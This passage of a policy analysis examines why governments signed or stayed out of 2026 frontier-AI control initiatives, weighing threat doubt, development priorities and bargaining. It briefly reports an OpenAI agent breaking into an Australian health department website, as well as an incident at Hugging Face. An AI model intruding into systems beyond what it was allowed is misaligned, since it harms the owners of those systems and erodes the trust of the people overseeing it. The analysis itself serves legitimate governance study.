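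OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach supports the same conclusion. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia for another four weeks, and then wrote to an address meant for the public. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister thought OpenAI had taken too long. The tabled messages show that officials worried the company might announce the breach before they were ready. A company that decides when a government learns of a danger has some power over how the government responds. PM&C's review blames market incentives to develop AI quickly and calls for rules that make safety equally attractive.

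Other governments suspect that the warnings also serve the companies' home states. Pakistan's foreign minister supported pacing frontier AI but told the Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". China's ambassador accused unnamed major powers of using their lead in AI to seek "digital hegemony".

A company's motive doesn't show whether its warning is accurate. A firm may exaggerate one danger to win customers and hide another to avoid a fine. The Australian case suggests that a government can respond by checking the warning. Services Australia did not have to decide whether it trusted OpenAI, because its own staff and a firm of testers checked the server and found the flaw. Britain founded its institute to check the abilities of new models in the same way. But the parliamentary committee's list of ten gaps includes the lack of any legal power to obtain a model and the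 lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, so the institute still relies on the companies' goodwill.

PM&C recommends building closer ties with the companies through secondments and staff exchanges, and by encouraging them to open research offices in Australia. This would help officials learn more, but it would also make them more dependent on the firms they are supposed to check.

Most countries do not have that choice. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. If OpenAI's agent had broken into the health ministry of a low-income country and the company had sent the same email, the ministry might have had nobody who could check whether it was true.

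## What agreement would cost, and who would decide

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Its signatories want every region to have scientific expertise and evaluations it can trust, which would help countries that cannot check a warning for themselves. They also want rules for developers and perhaps a new international institution. A government can believe every warning in the text and still object to the rules or the institution. The rules are the remedy, which is the third level of agreement, and the institution is the forum, which is the fourth.

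If states agreed that no company may release a model above a certain capability until independent experts had tested it, the United States would delay its own companies' sales and perhaps shorten their lead over China. Kenya has no company making such models, so the rule would burden it very little at first. The burden might grow later if Kenyan firms could no longer download capable models for free, or if a Kenyan developer grew large enough to build models that needed testing.

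Somebody also has to set the threshold, choose the testers and decide what happens when a model fails a test. If the states that host the developers do this, Kenya has no way to stop them changing the rules. If every UN member has one vote, the United States could lose a vote about its own companies. So governments often object to a forum because of the rules it might make later, as developing countries did when they opposed the Security Council's 2007 debate on climate change.

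### The Call for Control

The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, has three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give all regions access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
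3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories do not say which authority would make the testing mandatory, and nobody pledged money for the scientific capacity. The most intrusive item is verification, which would let outsiders check a country's developers, but the signatories ask UN members only to "explore" an institution that could do it. They do not say who would vote in that institution or pay for it. A government that signed has therefore agreed that the danger is real and that companies need outside testing, but it has agreed to little more about the forum than that the UN should be involved.

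The signatories promise to address the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This is a weak promise, because it would allow the present gap to last for ever. It could still help a poorer signatory such as Kenya. If other states later proposed a licence that cut off free models, Kenya could cite a sentence that the leaders of Germany and Canada had signed. The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 went further by committing to promote access to AI to reduce digital divides. More than 60 signatories backed it, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

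The Call began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, though her signature does not commit the EU's member states. The first signatories included Germany, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. France added its support on 23 September. Two days later the list had reached 26 countries but still lacked the United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). By 20 November it had reached 32, Global Issues reports. Six countries joined in the first four days and six more in the next eight weeks.

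The organisers began with people they knew. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, texted Mark Carney of Canada, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." A country may be missing from the first list only because its leader was not one of Støre's contacts.

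Signing also committed signatories to little. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the Call involved no treaty, obligation or sanctions. He described it as a promise to want to make rules, not the rules themselves. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, added that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, reports both criticisms and that Støre accepts that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

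### The Paris Call and the UN panel

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that signed the resulting text on 9 November (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the next day's list, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 20 November, 17 states had signed.

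In Paris, the companies promised more than they had in public before. They said they would build mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and disclose known risks. The governments accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agreed to work towards common evaluation methods and faster alerts about serious incidents, including cases where AI escapes control.

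In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities would set or recognize safety standards. Internationally, the signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. One important difference between versions of the text is that the Élysée's and the Dutch list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

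*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call has no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked teeth. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Far more governments have backed the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The other 72 member states did not vote.

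| Text or vote | States in support | What a supporter takes on | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, February 2026 | 117 | Almost nothing, since the panel only advises | The General Assembly appoints the experts |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20, then 32 | Outside testing of companies, shared incident reports | Perhaps a new institution under the UN |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6, then 17 | Common evaluation methods, shared alerts, protection for whistleblowers | Mostly national authorities |

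Support was widest where agreement required the least of states and every state had a vote. The numbers are not directly comparable, though, because the General Assembly puts a question to all 193 members, whereas Macron chose whom to invite. Støre approached some leaders himself before he and Finland's Alexander Stubb opened the Call to the rest.

### Four explanations for who signed

Diplomats and commentators explain these lists in several ways, and four of the explanations are simple enough to test:

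- Leading AI company. A country that is home to a frontier developer refuses, since the rules would bind its own firms. Read strictly, this covers only the United States and China.
- American alliance. A country that depends on American military protection refuses, since Washington opposes international control.
- Income. Rich countries sign, while poorer ones put growth first and refuse.
- Say in the forum. A country that already has a special say refuses, since a new body would dilute it, and other countries sign to gain one. A permanent seat on the Security Council is a rough measure of this.

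In the table, "yes" under an explanation means that, if the explanation were right, the country would have signed the Call at its launch. Countries count as rich only if the World Bank's 2025 grouping lists them as high-income.

| Country | Leading AI company | American alliance | Income | Say in the forum | Signed the Call, 21 September | Signed the Paris Call, by 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
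| United States | No | Does not apply | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but joined on 23 September | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
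| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A country's existing say in the forum fits eight of the table's eleven rows, and having a leading company fits six. Alliance with the United States fits five of ten, and income fits four. These scores depend heavily on which countries the table includes. Adding Germany and Denmark would improve the forum explanation's score, and adding Austria and Sweden would lower it.

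Both explanations fit the whole UN membership poorly. If only countries with frontier companies or permanent seats had reason to refuse, nearly 190 states should have signed the Call, but only 20 initially did. The explanations may account for why powerful states stayed away, but they explain almost nothing about why those 20 signed and the other 170 or so ordinary states did not.

Contrary to expectation, America's allies were more likely than other countries to sign. Eleven of its 31 NATO allies signed at launch, compared with nine of the UN's other 161 members. Norway led the campaign after joining Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for AI and semiconductors (Norwegian government, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). The United Arab Emirates, which relies on American chips for its large AI data centres, also signed. Fear of Washington might still explain some absences,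 such as Poland's, but there is no direct evidence for that.

Income explains which countries signed better on the full list than in the table. Fifteen of the first 20 signatories are high-income countries, although only about a third of UN members are, and none is a low-income country. Existing ties between countries may matter as much as wealth, since six of the 20 are Nordic or Baltic neighbours. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and Moldova signed despite having lower incomes, and Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed the Paris Call within a day.

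Simply having a domestic AI company does not seem to deter governments from supporting the Call. Canada has Cohere, France has Mistral and the Emirates have developed their own models, yet all three governments support it. Cohere and Mistral also signed the Paris Call. A company behind the leaders may even gain from rules that slow the leaders down.

Whether a country joins seems to depend more on what it hopes to decide than on whether it has a veto. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council had joined the Call at its launch, but France joined on the day it chaired the Council's meeting on AI. Britain did not, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement through Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 12 November, Britain promised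 Norway closer cooperation on AI security and international governance (UK government, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain was therefore willing to address the subject and to work with Norway, but it had its own forum in mind.

Britain and Japan both signed the Paris Call, which leaves standards to national authorities. Japan had another reason to prefer it, because the text credits the Hiroshima process, a set of AI principles Japan started as G7 chair in 2023. Canada has its own proposal, Carney's "technology stability" body. Several governments that accept the danger are competing to host the response, and they may sign a rival's text late or not at all.

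None of the four theories explains why Switzerland did not sign on the first day. It is rich and has no frontier company, American alliance or veto, so all four predict that it would have signed. It may have wanted to look neutral as host of the next AI summit, or perhaps nobody asked it in time. India is nearly as hard to explain, since only the theory about income fits it, and several richer countries also stayed away.

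### Does dislike of the remedy cause disbelief in the threat?

The four explanations assume that governments first judge the danger and then weigh the remedy. Some critics of the American position think instead that governments deny a danger because they dislike what they would have to do about it.

Experiments on individuals support this. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, together with one of two remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans accepted the forecast, compared with 55 per cent when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The effect is not confined to conservatives. In another of their experiments, people who favoured gun control played down violent burglary when the proposed answer was looser gun laws. Campbell and Kay called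 this "solution aversion".

Zeff and colleagues report that other leaders and their aides see the United States as reluctant to face the risks of a technology that drives its stock market and growth. Those leaders are in dispute with Washington, so the order of events is better evidence of its motives. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, as part of a drive to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Twenty months later, when foreign governments were about to propose international control, he called the existential threat a "hoax". This sequence fits solution aversion, but Trump may have doubted the danger all along without saying so.

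A president may also oppose expensive rules on AI because he sincerely thinks it will never escape human control. Self-interest can also make a government more likely to believe in a threat. Rules that mostly bind American and Chinese companies cost Norway little and give it influence, which may make the danger easier for Norwegian ministers to believe. Neither this nor America's commercial interest shows that Norway's ministers or Trump are wrong about the risk.

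To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to see how a government responds when only the proposal or only the evidence changes. If dislike of the remedy causes the disbelief, a less burdensome remedy or a different forum should make the government more willing to admit the danger, even if the evidence is unchanged. If doubt comes first, a less burdensome remedy should make little difference, but strong new evidence should change what the government says. Private records, such as intelligence assessments written before anyone had proposed a rule, would also help.

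The American record gives some support to both. Trump kept dismissing the existential threat even after the break-in at Hugging Face. But his administration was willing to set up the channel with China, where it was asked only to talk, though the incidents it had in mind may have been much smaller than extinction.

Most other governments outside the Call have not denied the danger, so solution aversion does not apply to them. In May 2024, 27 countries agreed at Seoul that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" by helping people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists India, Indonesia and Nigeria among them, as well as the United States under President Biden. Only nine of the 27 were among the Call's first signatories.

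China did not join that statement, but at the 2023 Bletchley summit its vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that AI must always remain under human control and that every country has a right to use it, according to Courthouse News. The Call's signatories wrote much the same about control three years later, and China still did not sign. More evidence of AI's dangers would do little to change that, so the objection must be to the testing of Chinese companies, the proposed institution, or a text that other countries wrote.

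Britain's G20 presidency may offer a cleaner comparison. The G20 is not part of the UN, and it includes the United States, China and India. It works by consensus, so none of them would have to accept a rule it opposed. If the United States endorsed a description of the danger there that it had refused at the UN, its objection would have been to the UN. If it refused again, with no institution proposed and no duty placed on its companies, the likelier reason would be doubt about the danger.

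## Priority disagreement: when other problems come first

Britain's G20 meeting could show whether a government doubts the danger of AI or just dislikes the UN. It would show much less about a government that accepts the danger, has nothing against the UN and still does very little. Such a government's finance minister may agree with all of the Call for Control but give priority to hospitals that are short of drugs and a power supply that fails most evenings.

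Priority disagreement is resistance that comes from ranking other problems higher and would remain even if a government had nothing to gain by voicing it. One way to recognise it is to ask what would change the government's mind. Better evidence might persuade a president who thinks AI risk is fiction, and a seat on the board might win over Marenda, the invented country that rejected a licensing scheme. Neither would do much to persuade a country that can't spare the staff for an AI safety office, but an offer to pay the salaries probably would.

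A government can accept the danger, the security label, the remedy and the forum, and still postpone action on AI. These four levels of agreement do not measure how much weight it gives to the subject.

Ranking AI low is hard to separate from doubting the danger, because a problem's rank depends partly on how likely it seems. Two ministers may both say they accept the danger, though one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the other at one in ten. The second would have trouble justifying a delay.

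### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth AI summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven subjects: skills, social access, trust, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources and economic growth. The endorsers wanted affordable AI that works in every country, and training for the people who will use it. They did not mention loss of control, biological weapons or catastrophe. In a short passage on security, they said it was important and referred to voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

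The official list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming. By March the number of countries had risen to 92, according to a policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish for the South Centre, a think tank in Geneva that belongs to the governments of developing countries.

The Declaration is poor evidence that developing countries doubt the danger, because the United States, Britain, China and Russia endorsed it too. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, reports that on the last day in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and argued that focusing policy on safety holds back competition. A host who wanted an American endorsement that week could say little about catastrophic risk. Kenya, Norway and Singapore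 also endorsed the Declaration, and seven months later they signed the Call for Control.

The AI companies also changed their promises. At Seoul in 2024, they promised plans for managing severe risks. In New Delhi, Narayanan and Danish report, they promised to share more about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and settings. This was a retreat on catastrophic risk, but a farmer who asks a chatbot about pesticides in a language its developers never tested also has a safety problem, and a more immediate one.

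Some people who wanted AI policy to put development first also worried about the speed of AI. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Davison, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down." She described India's approach as a "third way" between unchecked American innovation and European regulation.

The Declaration does not offer much for development either. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* calls its governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and says the Declaration barely addresses how countries would close gaps in infrastructure, computing power and capital. Investors pledged more than $200 billion at the summit, but separately from anything governments agreed.

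### The South Centre and the African Union

The clearest statement of the ranking came five months later at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the countries of the Global South. Its seven requests include finance, technology transfer, open-source AI, control over national data, and rules that are compatible without being uniform. A government might want all of these whatever it thought about catastrophic AI risk.

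The last of the seven requests concerns safety. The South Centre wants developing countries to help set standards, "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks", and to have institutions that can test and verify AI systems. It treats safety as a skill that developing countries lack and should acquire.

Some of the South Centre's members have supported other texts while putting development first. South Africa signed the Call for Control two months after the Geneva statement, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call in November. The South Centre's staff cannot commit those governments to anything, so the statement is better evidence of what members have in common than of any one country's view.

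In July 2024, the African Union, which includes every African state, endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". The strategy recommends that governments use AI for development, build skills and infrastructure, limit risks, attract investment and cooperate with one another. Most of the risks it covers are ones Africans already face or soon could, such as bias, disinformation, lost jobs and damage to local cultures.

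A month earlier, in June 2024, the African Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with wars and coups, had asked for a study of how AI might harm peace, security, democracy and development. African governments could evidently treat AI as a security issue when they chose to, but they focused their continental strategy on development.

An African summit in Kigali in April 2025 produced a declaration with a similar emphasis. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes the declaration as optimistic about technology, with less attention to systemic risk.

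### Malaria nets against AI safety

The argument about money is the simplest to state. Take a state of 30 million people with $10 million to spend. Assume, since nobody has measured it, that spending the money on frontier AI safety would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by one in ten million. The expected number of lives saved is the population multiplied by the fall in risk:

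30,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 3

If malaria nets save a life for every $5,000 spent, which is close to published estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the same money would save 2,000 people.

| Use of the $10 million | Assumption | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $5,000 a life | 2,000 |
| AI safety, counting the country's own people | Risk falls by 1 in 10 million | 3 |
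| AI safety, counting everyone in the world | The same fall in risk for 8.2 billion people | 820 |
| AI safety, counting the country's own people | Risk falls by 1 in 15,000 | 2,000 |

A health minister can choose bed nets over AI safety without denying that AI is dangerous. To match the nets, AI safety spending would have to reduce risk by about 670 times the amount assumed. A state with no frontier developer would struggle to achieve that alone, because it has no company to inspect and no model to hold back. But no one can rule it out, so two ministers who seem to disagree about priorities may actually disagree about how much the spending would reduce risk, which neither can measure.

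The third row of the table shows why rich countries, or a shared fund, have better reason to pay. If the money cut the risk for the whole world, it would save an expected 820 lives, only three of them in the country that paid. Counting future generations would make the figure much larger, but few finance ministries budget that way.

This arithmetic explains why a poor country does not build an AI safety institute, but not why a government would refuse to sign a text that costs nothing. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call despite its poverty.

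Signing places some burden on a government. A foreign ministry with a handful of lawyers has to read the text, and its government may expect a free promise to lead to an expensive one. These burdens explain a missing signature much better than they explain an argued refusal. A shortage of money may keep a delegation quiet, but it doesn't explain why Nigeria's vice president dismissed the warnings as "paranoia".

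Wiaterek and colleagues reject the choice between safety and innovation. They argue that safety and security are necessary for lasting innovation because people and investors avoid technology they do not trust. One of their examples is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose security and institutional backing reassured its users. M-PESA's success is good evidence for protecting customers, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Kenya should spend money on preventing an American AI model from escaping human control.

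Their figures on cyberattacks are more useful to a finance minister. In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency, and Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP. If the imaginary state's income is $1,500 a person, its economy is worth $45 billion, and a similar attack would cost it about $1.1 billion. Spending $10 million on defence would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an attack by one percentage point.

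The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* estimates that a developing country's GDP per person could rise by 1.5 per cent if it moved from the quarter of countries with the most cyber incidents to the quarter with the fewest. Countries with fewer incidents may differ in other ways, such as having better-run governments, so the estimate probably overstates what security spending alone would achieve.

A government that ranks development first can have good reason to pay for protection against AI-assisted hacking. It would have less reason to pay for research on loss of control, because most of the benefit would go to other countries.

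### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Campaigners and scholars also object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They describe critics who think the debate uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that could go to present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They mostly side with the critics and want attention to shift from worst-case outcomes to how people build and use AI now. Because they read only papers about existential risk, their review cannot show whether other subjects lost attention.

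Research ICT Africa says, with its own region in mind, that discussions of AI safety often focus on frontier risks and ignore targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections.

The distraction argument holds only if warnings of catastrophe turn attention towards the future, and do so at the expense of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise and finds the argument largely unsupported. Attention to immediate concerns had not fallen as talk of existential risk grew, and in some cases it had also risen.

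The best direct test is an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024 and randomly assigned them to groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

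Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be. Those who had read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. In the first study, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

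One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest study did not reproduce it.

All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, so the experiment is weak evidence about Lagos or Dhaka. They saw the headlines once, whereas a minister may hear warnings from advisers and lobbyists for years. The main results also come from ratings, and a person can give two dangers high ratings at once, but a ministry that hires one more specialist in biological weapons may have to hire one fewer in discrimination law.

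*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiment is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Britain may be an example of institutional distraction, since its renamed AI Security Institute covers weapons and hacking but not bias. If ministers made that change to please the Trump administration, though, fear of catastrophe was not the cause.

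Harms in developing countries can also go unnoticed even when concern about extinction isn't drawing attention away from them. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, points out that databases of AI incidents give little context on anything outside Western countries. In *Reframing Impact*, Okolo (2026) therefore wants governments to work with local researchers and civil society to find out how AI is affecting their own countries.

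Campaigners may do better to start with harms more familiar than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about lost jobs and mental health. A government that already worries about AI-made hate speech might also listen to a campaigner who starts there and then explains that the same lack of testing could allow something worse.

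### Other people's machines

Another argument concerns who makes AI and who profits from it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes how a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres. The largest American cloud companies plan to spend more on infrastructure than many countries produce in a year. The report also expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if current patterns of use continue. A familiar complaint in climate debates is that whoever creates a danger should pay to control it, and in the case of AI critics can add that those who create the danger also profit from it.

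A developing country's government might add that its people are less exposed. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries.

That difference applies to harm from using AI, such as losing office work to it, but it offers no protection against what other people do with AI. A pathogen designed with a chatbot's help would spread just as easily in a country where hardly anyone has a computer. A foreign company's AI agent has already broken into an Australian government website.

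Poorer countries are also much less able to respond. The UN's technology envoy cites 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams are specialists who investigate attacks and help restore systems. High-income countries have about twice as many people, so the gap per person is about forty to one, and they have more systems for criminals to attack. But six teams is still very few. Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security, resilience* reports that only a fifth of low-income countries have a fully functional team, which would be about five countries.

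The comparison leaves out middle-income countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya, where most people in the developing world live. Some poorer countries are catching up. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic.

The reply about borders shows that distance from the developers doesn't keep a country safe, but it supports some remedies more than others. A government convinced by it could set up a response team and still see no reason to join an international licensing scheme. A government that expects to suffer from systems it cannot inspect also has a reason to want a say in how developers test them, which is one of the South Centre's requests. Barbados agreed to host a summit on AI safety with the UN on 23 November 2026. Global Issues reports that the plan included a session on access and linguistic diversity,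 so the hosts apparently thought one summit could cover both subjects.

### Budgets, power lines and opinion polls

A government can say that development comes first because it believes so or because the claim is useful. If the government is sincere, that priority should also show up in decisions unrelated to AI negotiations.

Government budgets mostly support the claim that other problems come first. The UN's trade and development agency estimated in 2025 that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest on public debt than on health or on education. A treasury in that position has to turn down requests that its ministers think are good.

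India and Mexico also spend little on computer security, which protects against attacks that are already happening. MEA Tech Watch reports that each spends about $1 a person each year, while the United States and Canada spend about $30. Americans earn about thirty times as much as Indians on average, so India spends roughly the same share of its income on computer security as the United States does. Mexico's average income is several times India's, so it spends a much smaller share. India's low spending probably reflects poverty, while Mexico's suggests that computer security is a lower priority there.

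Access to basic services is a second check on the claim that other problems come first. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, and roughly 85 per cent of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The UN's telecommunications agency estimated that 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, against 94 per cent in high-income ones. A minister in a country where three-quarters of the population is offline has reason enough to put cables and power stations first, without any diplomatic motive. But these conditions apply more to low-income countries than to large middle-income ones, which include most of the developing countries with influence over AI rules. A government that buys large numbers of AI chips has a weaker case for saying it can't afford to test the systems that run on them.

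The research network Afrobarometer surveys people in about 39 African countries and asks which problems their government should address, without giving them a list to choose from. Unemployment and health are regularly near the top, and AI is not among the leading answers. These results support governments that say their citizens want jobs and health care first.

Surveys that ask directly about AI find plenty of concern in some developing countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 48 per cent of adults in Brazil said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50 per cent in the United States. A 2019 global poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation found that about half of people in Latin America expected AI mostly to cause harm over the next twenty years.

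Asian respondents are often more hopeful about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos polls online, so in poorer countries it mostly reaches people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average. The World Bank finds that attitudes vary widely between countries, and income alone doesn't explain the differences.

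Only 12 per cent of Kenyans and 14 per cent of Indians told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, Germans and Japanese. Kenya's government signed the Call for Control without waiting for public alarm. In India, 89 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI well, which would give the government some freedom to introduce strict rules or refuse foreign ones.

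Pew's question does not separate the fear of losing a job from the fear of losing control of AI, and Pew did not ask people what they would give up to reduce either danger. A Brazilian minister would be wrong to tell foreign diplomats that voters don't worry about AI. But the surveys can't show whether voters worry more about wages and hospitals, because Pew asked about AI on its own.

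## Strategic positioning: bargaining over the threat

A Brazilian minister who tells foreign diplomats that voters care more about wages than about AI may be reporting the government's priorities or starting a negotiation. Strategic positioning is resistance that a government voices to gain something, such as money, technology, votes or freedom from outside rules. The government would drop this resistance if it learned that nobody would offer anything in return, whereas a real disagreement about priorities would remain.

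### What governments bargain for

Many poorer governments ask for money or technology through issue linkage, the tactic Indonesia used with its virus samples. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. India and China stayed out because the substitutes cost more and Western companies controlled much of the technology. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. The fund started at $160 million over three years and would rise to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

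Some governments mainly want to keep outsiders from making rules for them. Russia's demand for consensus in AI talks would suit it equally well in talks about hacking or outer space. The United States has likewise objected to "global governance" of both migration and AI, two subjects with little in common.

A government may also want to keep its bloc together. A small member of the G77 needs the group's support on debt and climate finance, so it may repeat the group's position on AI without having thought much about the issue. Members can depart from the group's position, as Congo did in the Security Council's 2007 climate debate.

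Protecting a national AI industry is mostly a concern of richer states. In November 2023, about two weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act let makers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with American ones. All three governments are unlikely to have changed their minds about the danger in that time.

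A government may also take a great power's side to win its favour, though this is hard to distinguish from sincere agreement. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised the General Assembly in 2026 not to regulate AI in advance, a position Washington shares. The US Treasury had supported the Argentine peso with a $20 billion credit line in October 2025, so he had good reason to please the Americans. But Milei had campaigned as an opponent of most regulation, and he would probably have given the same speech without the money.

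### Why a free statement reveals little

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much one party can tell another when the two want different things and statements carry no direct penalty or reward. Their model fits a request for aid. Suppose a government needs between $0 and $100 million to test AI systems, every amount is equally likely, and only the government knows the figure. A donor wants to give exactly what the government needs, but the government wants $5 million more. Both dislike large departures from their preferred amount much more than small ones.

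If the donor believed every figure, the government would add $5 million to the truth. The donor would learn to subtract it, the government would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Vague statements can still work, and in this example the most informative arrangement has three of them:

| The government says its need is | True need | The donor gives |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to $13.3 million | $6.7 million |
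| Medium | $13.3 million to $46.7 million | $30 million |
| Large | Over $46.7 million | $73.3 million |

A government that needs $13.3 million would like $18.3 million, which is equally far from $6.7 million and $30 million, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. A government that needs less does better by telling the truth. The "large" category covers the widest range of needs, so the donor learns least about the governments in it.

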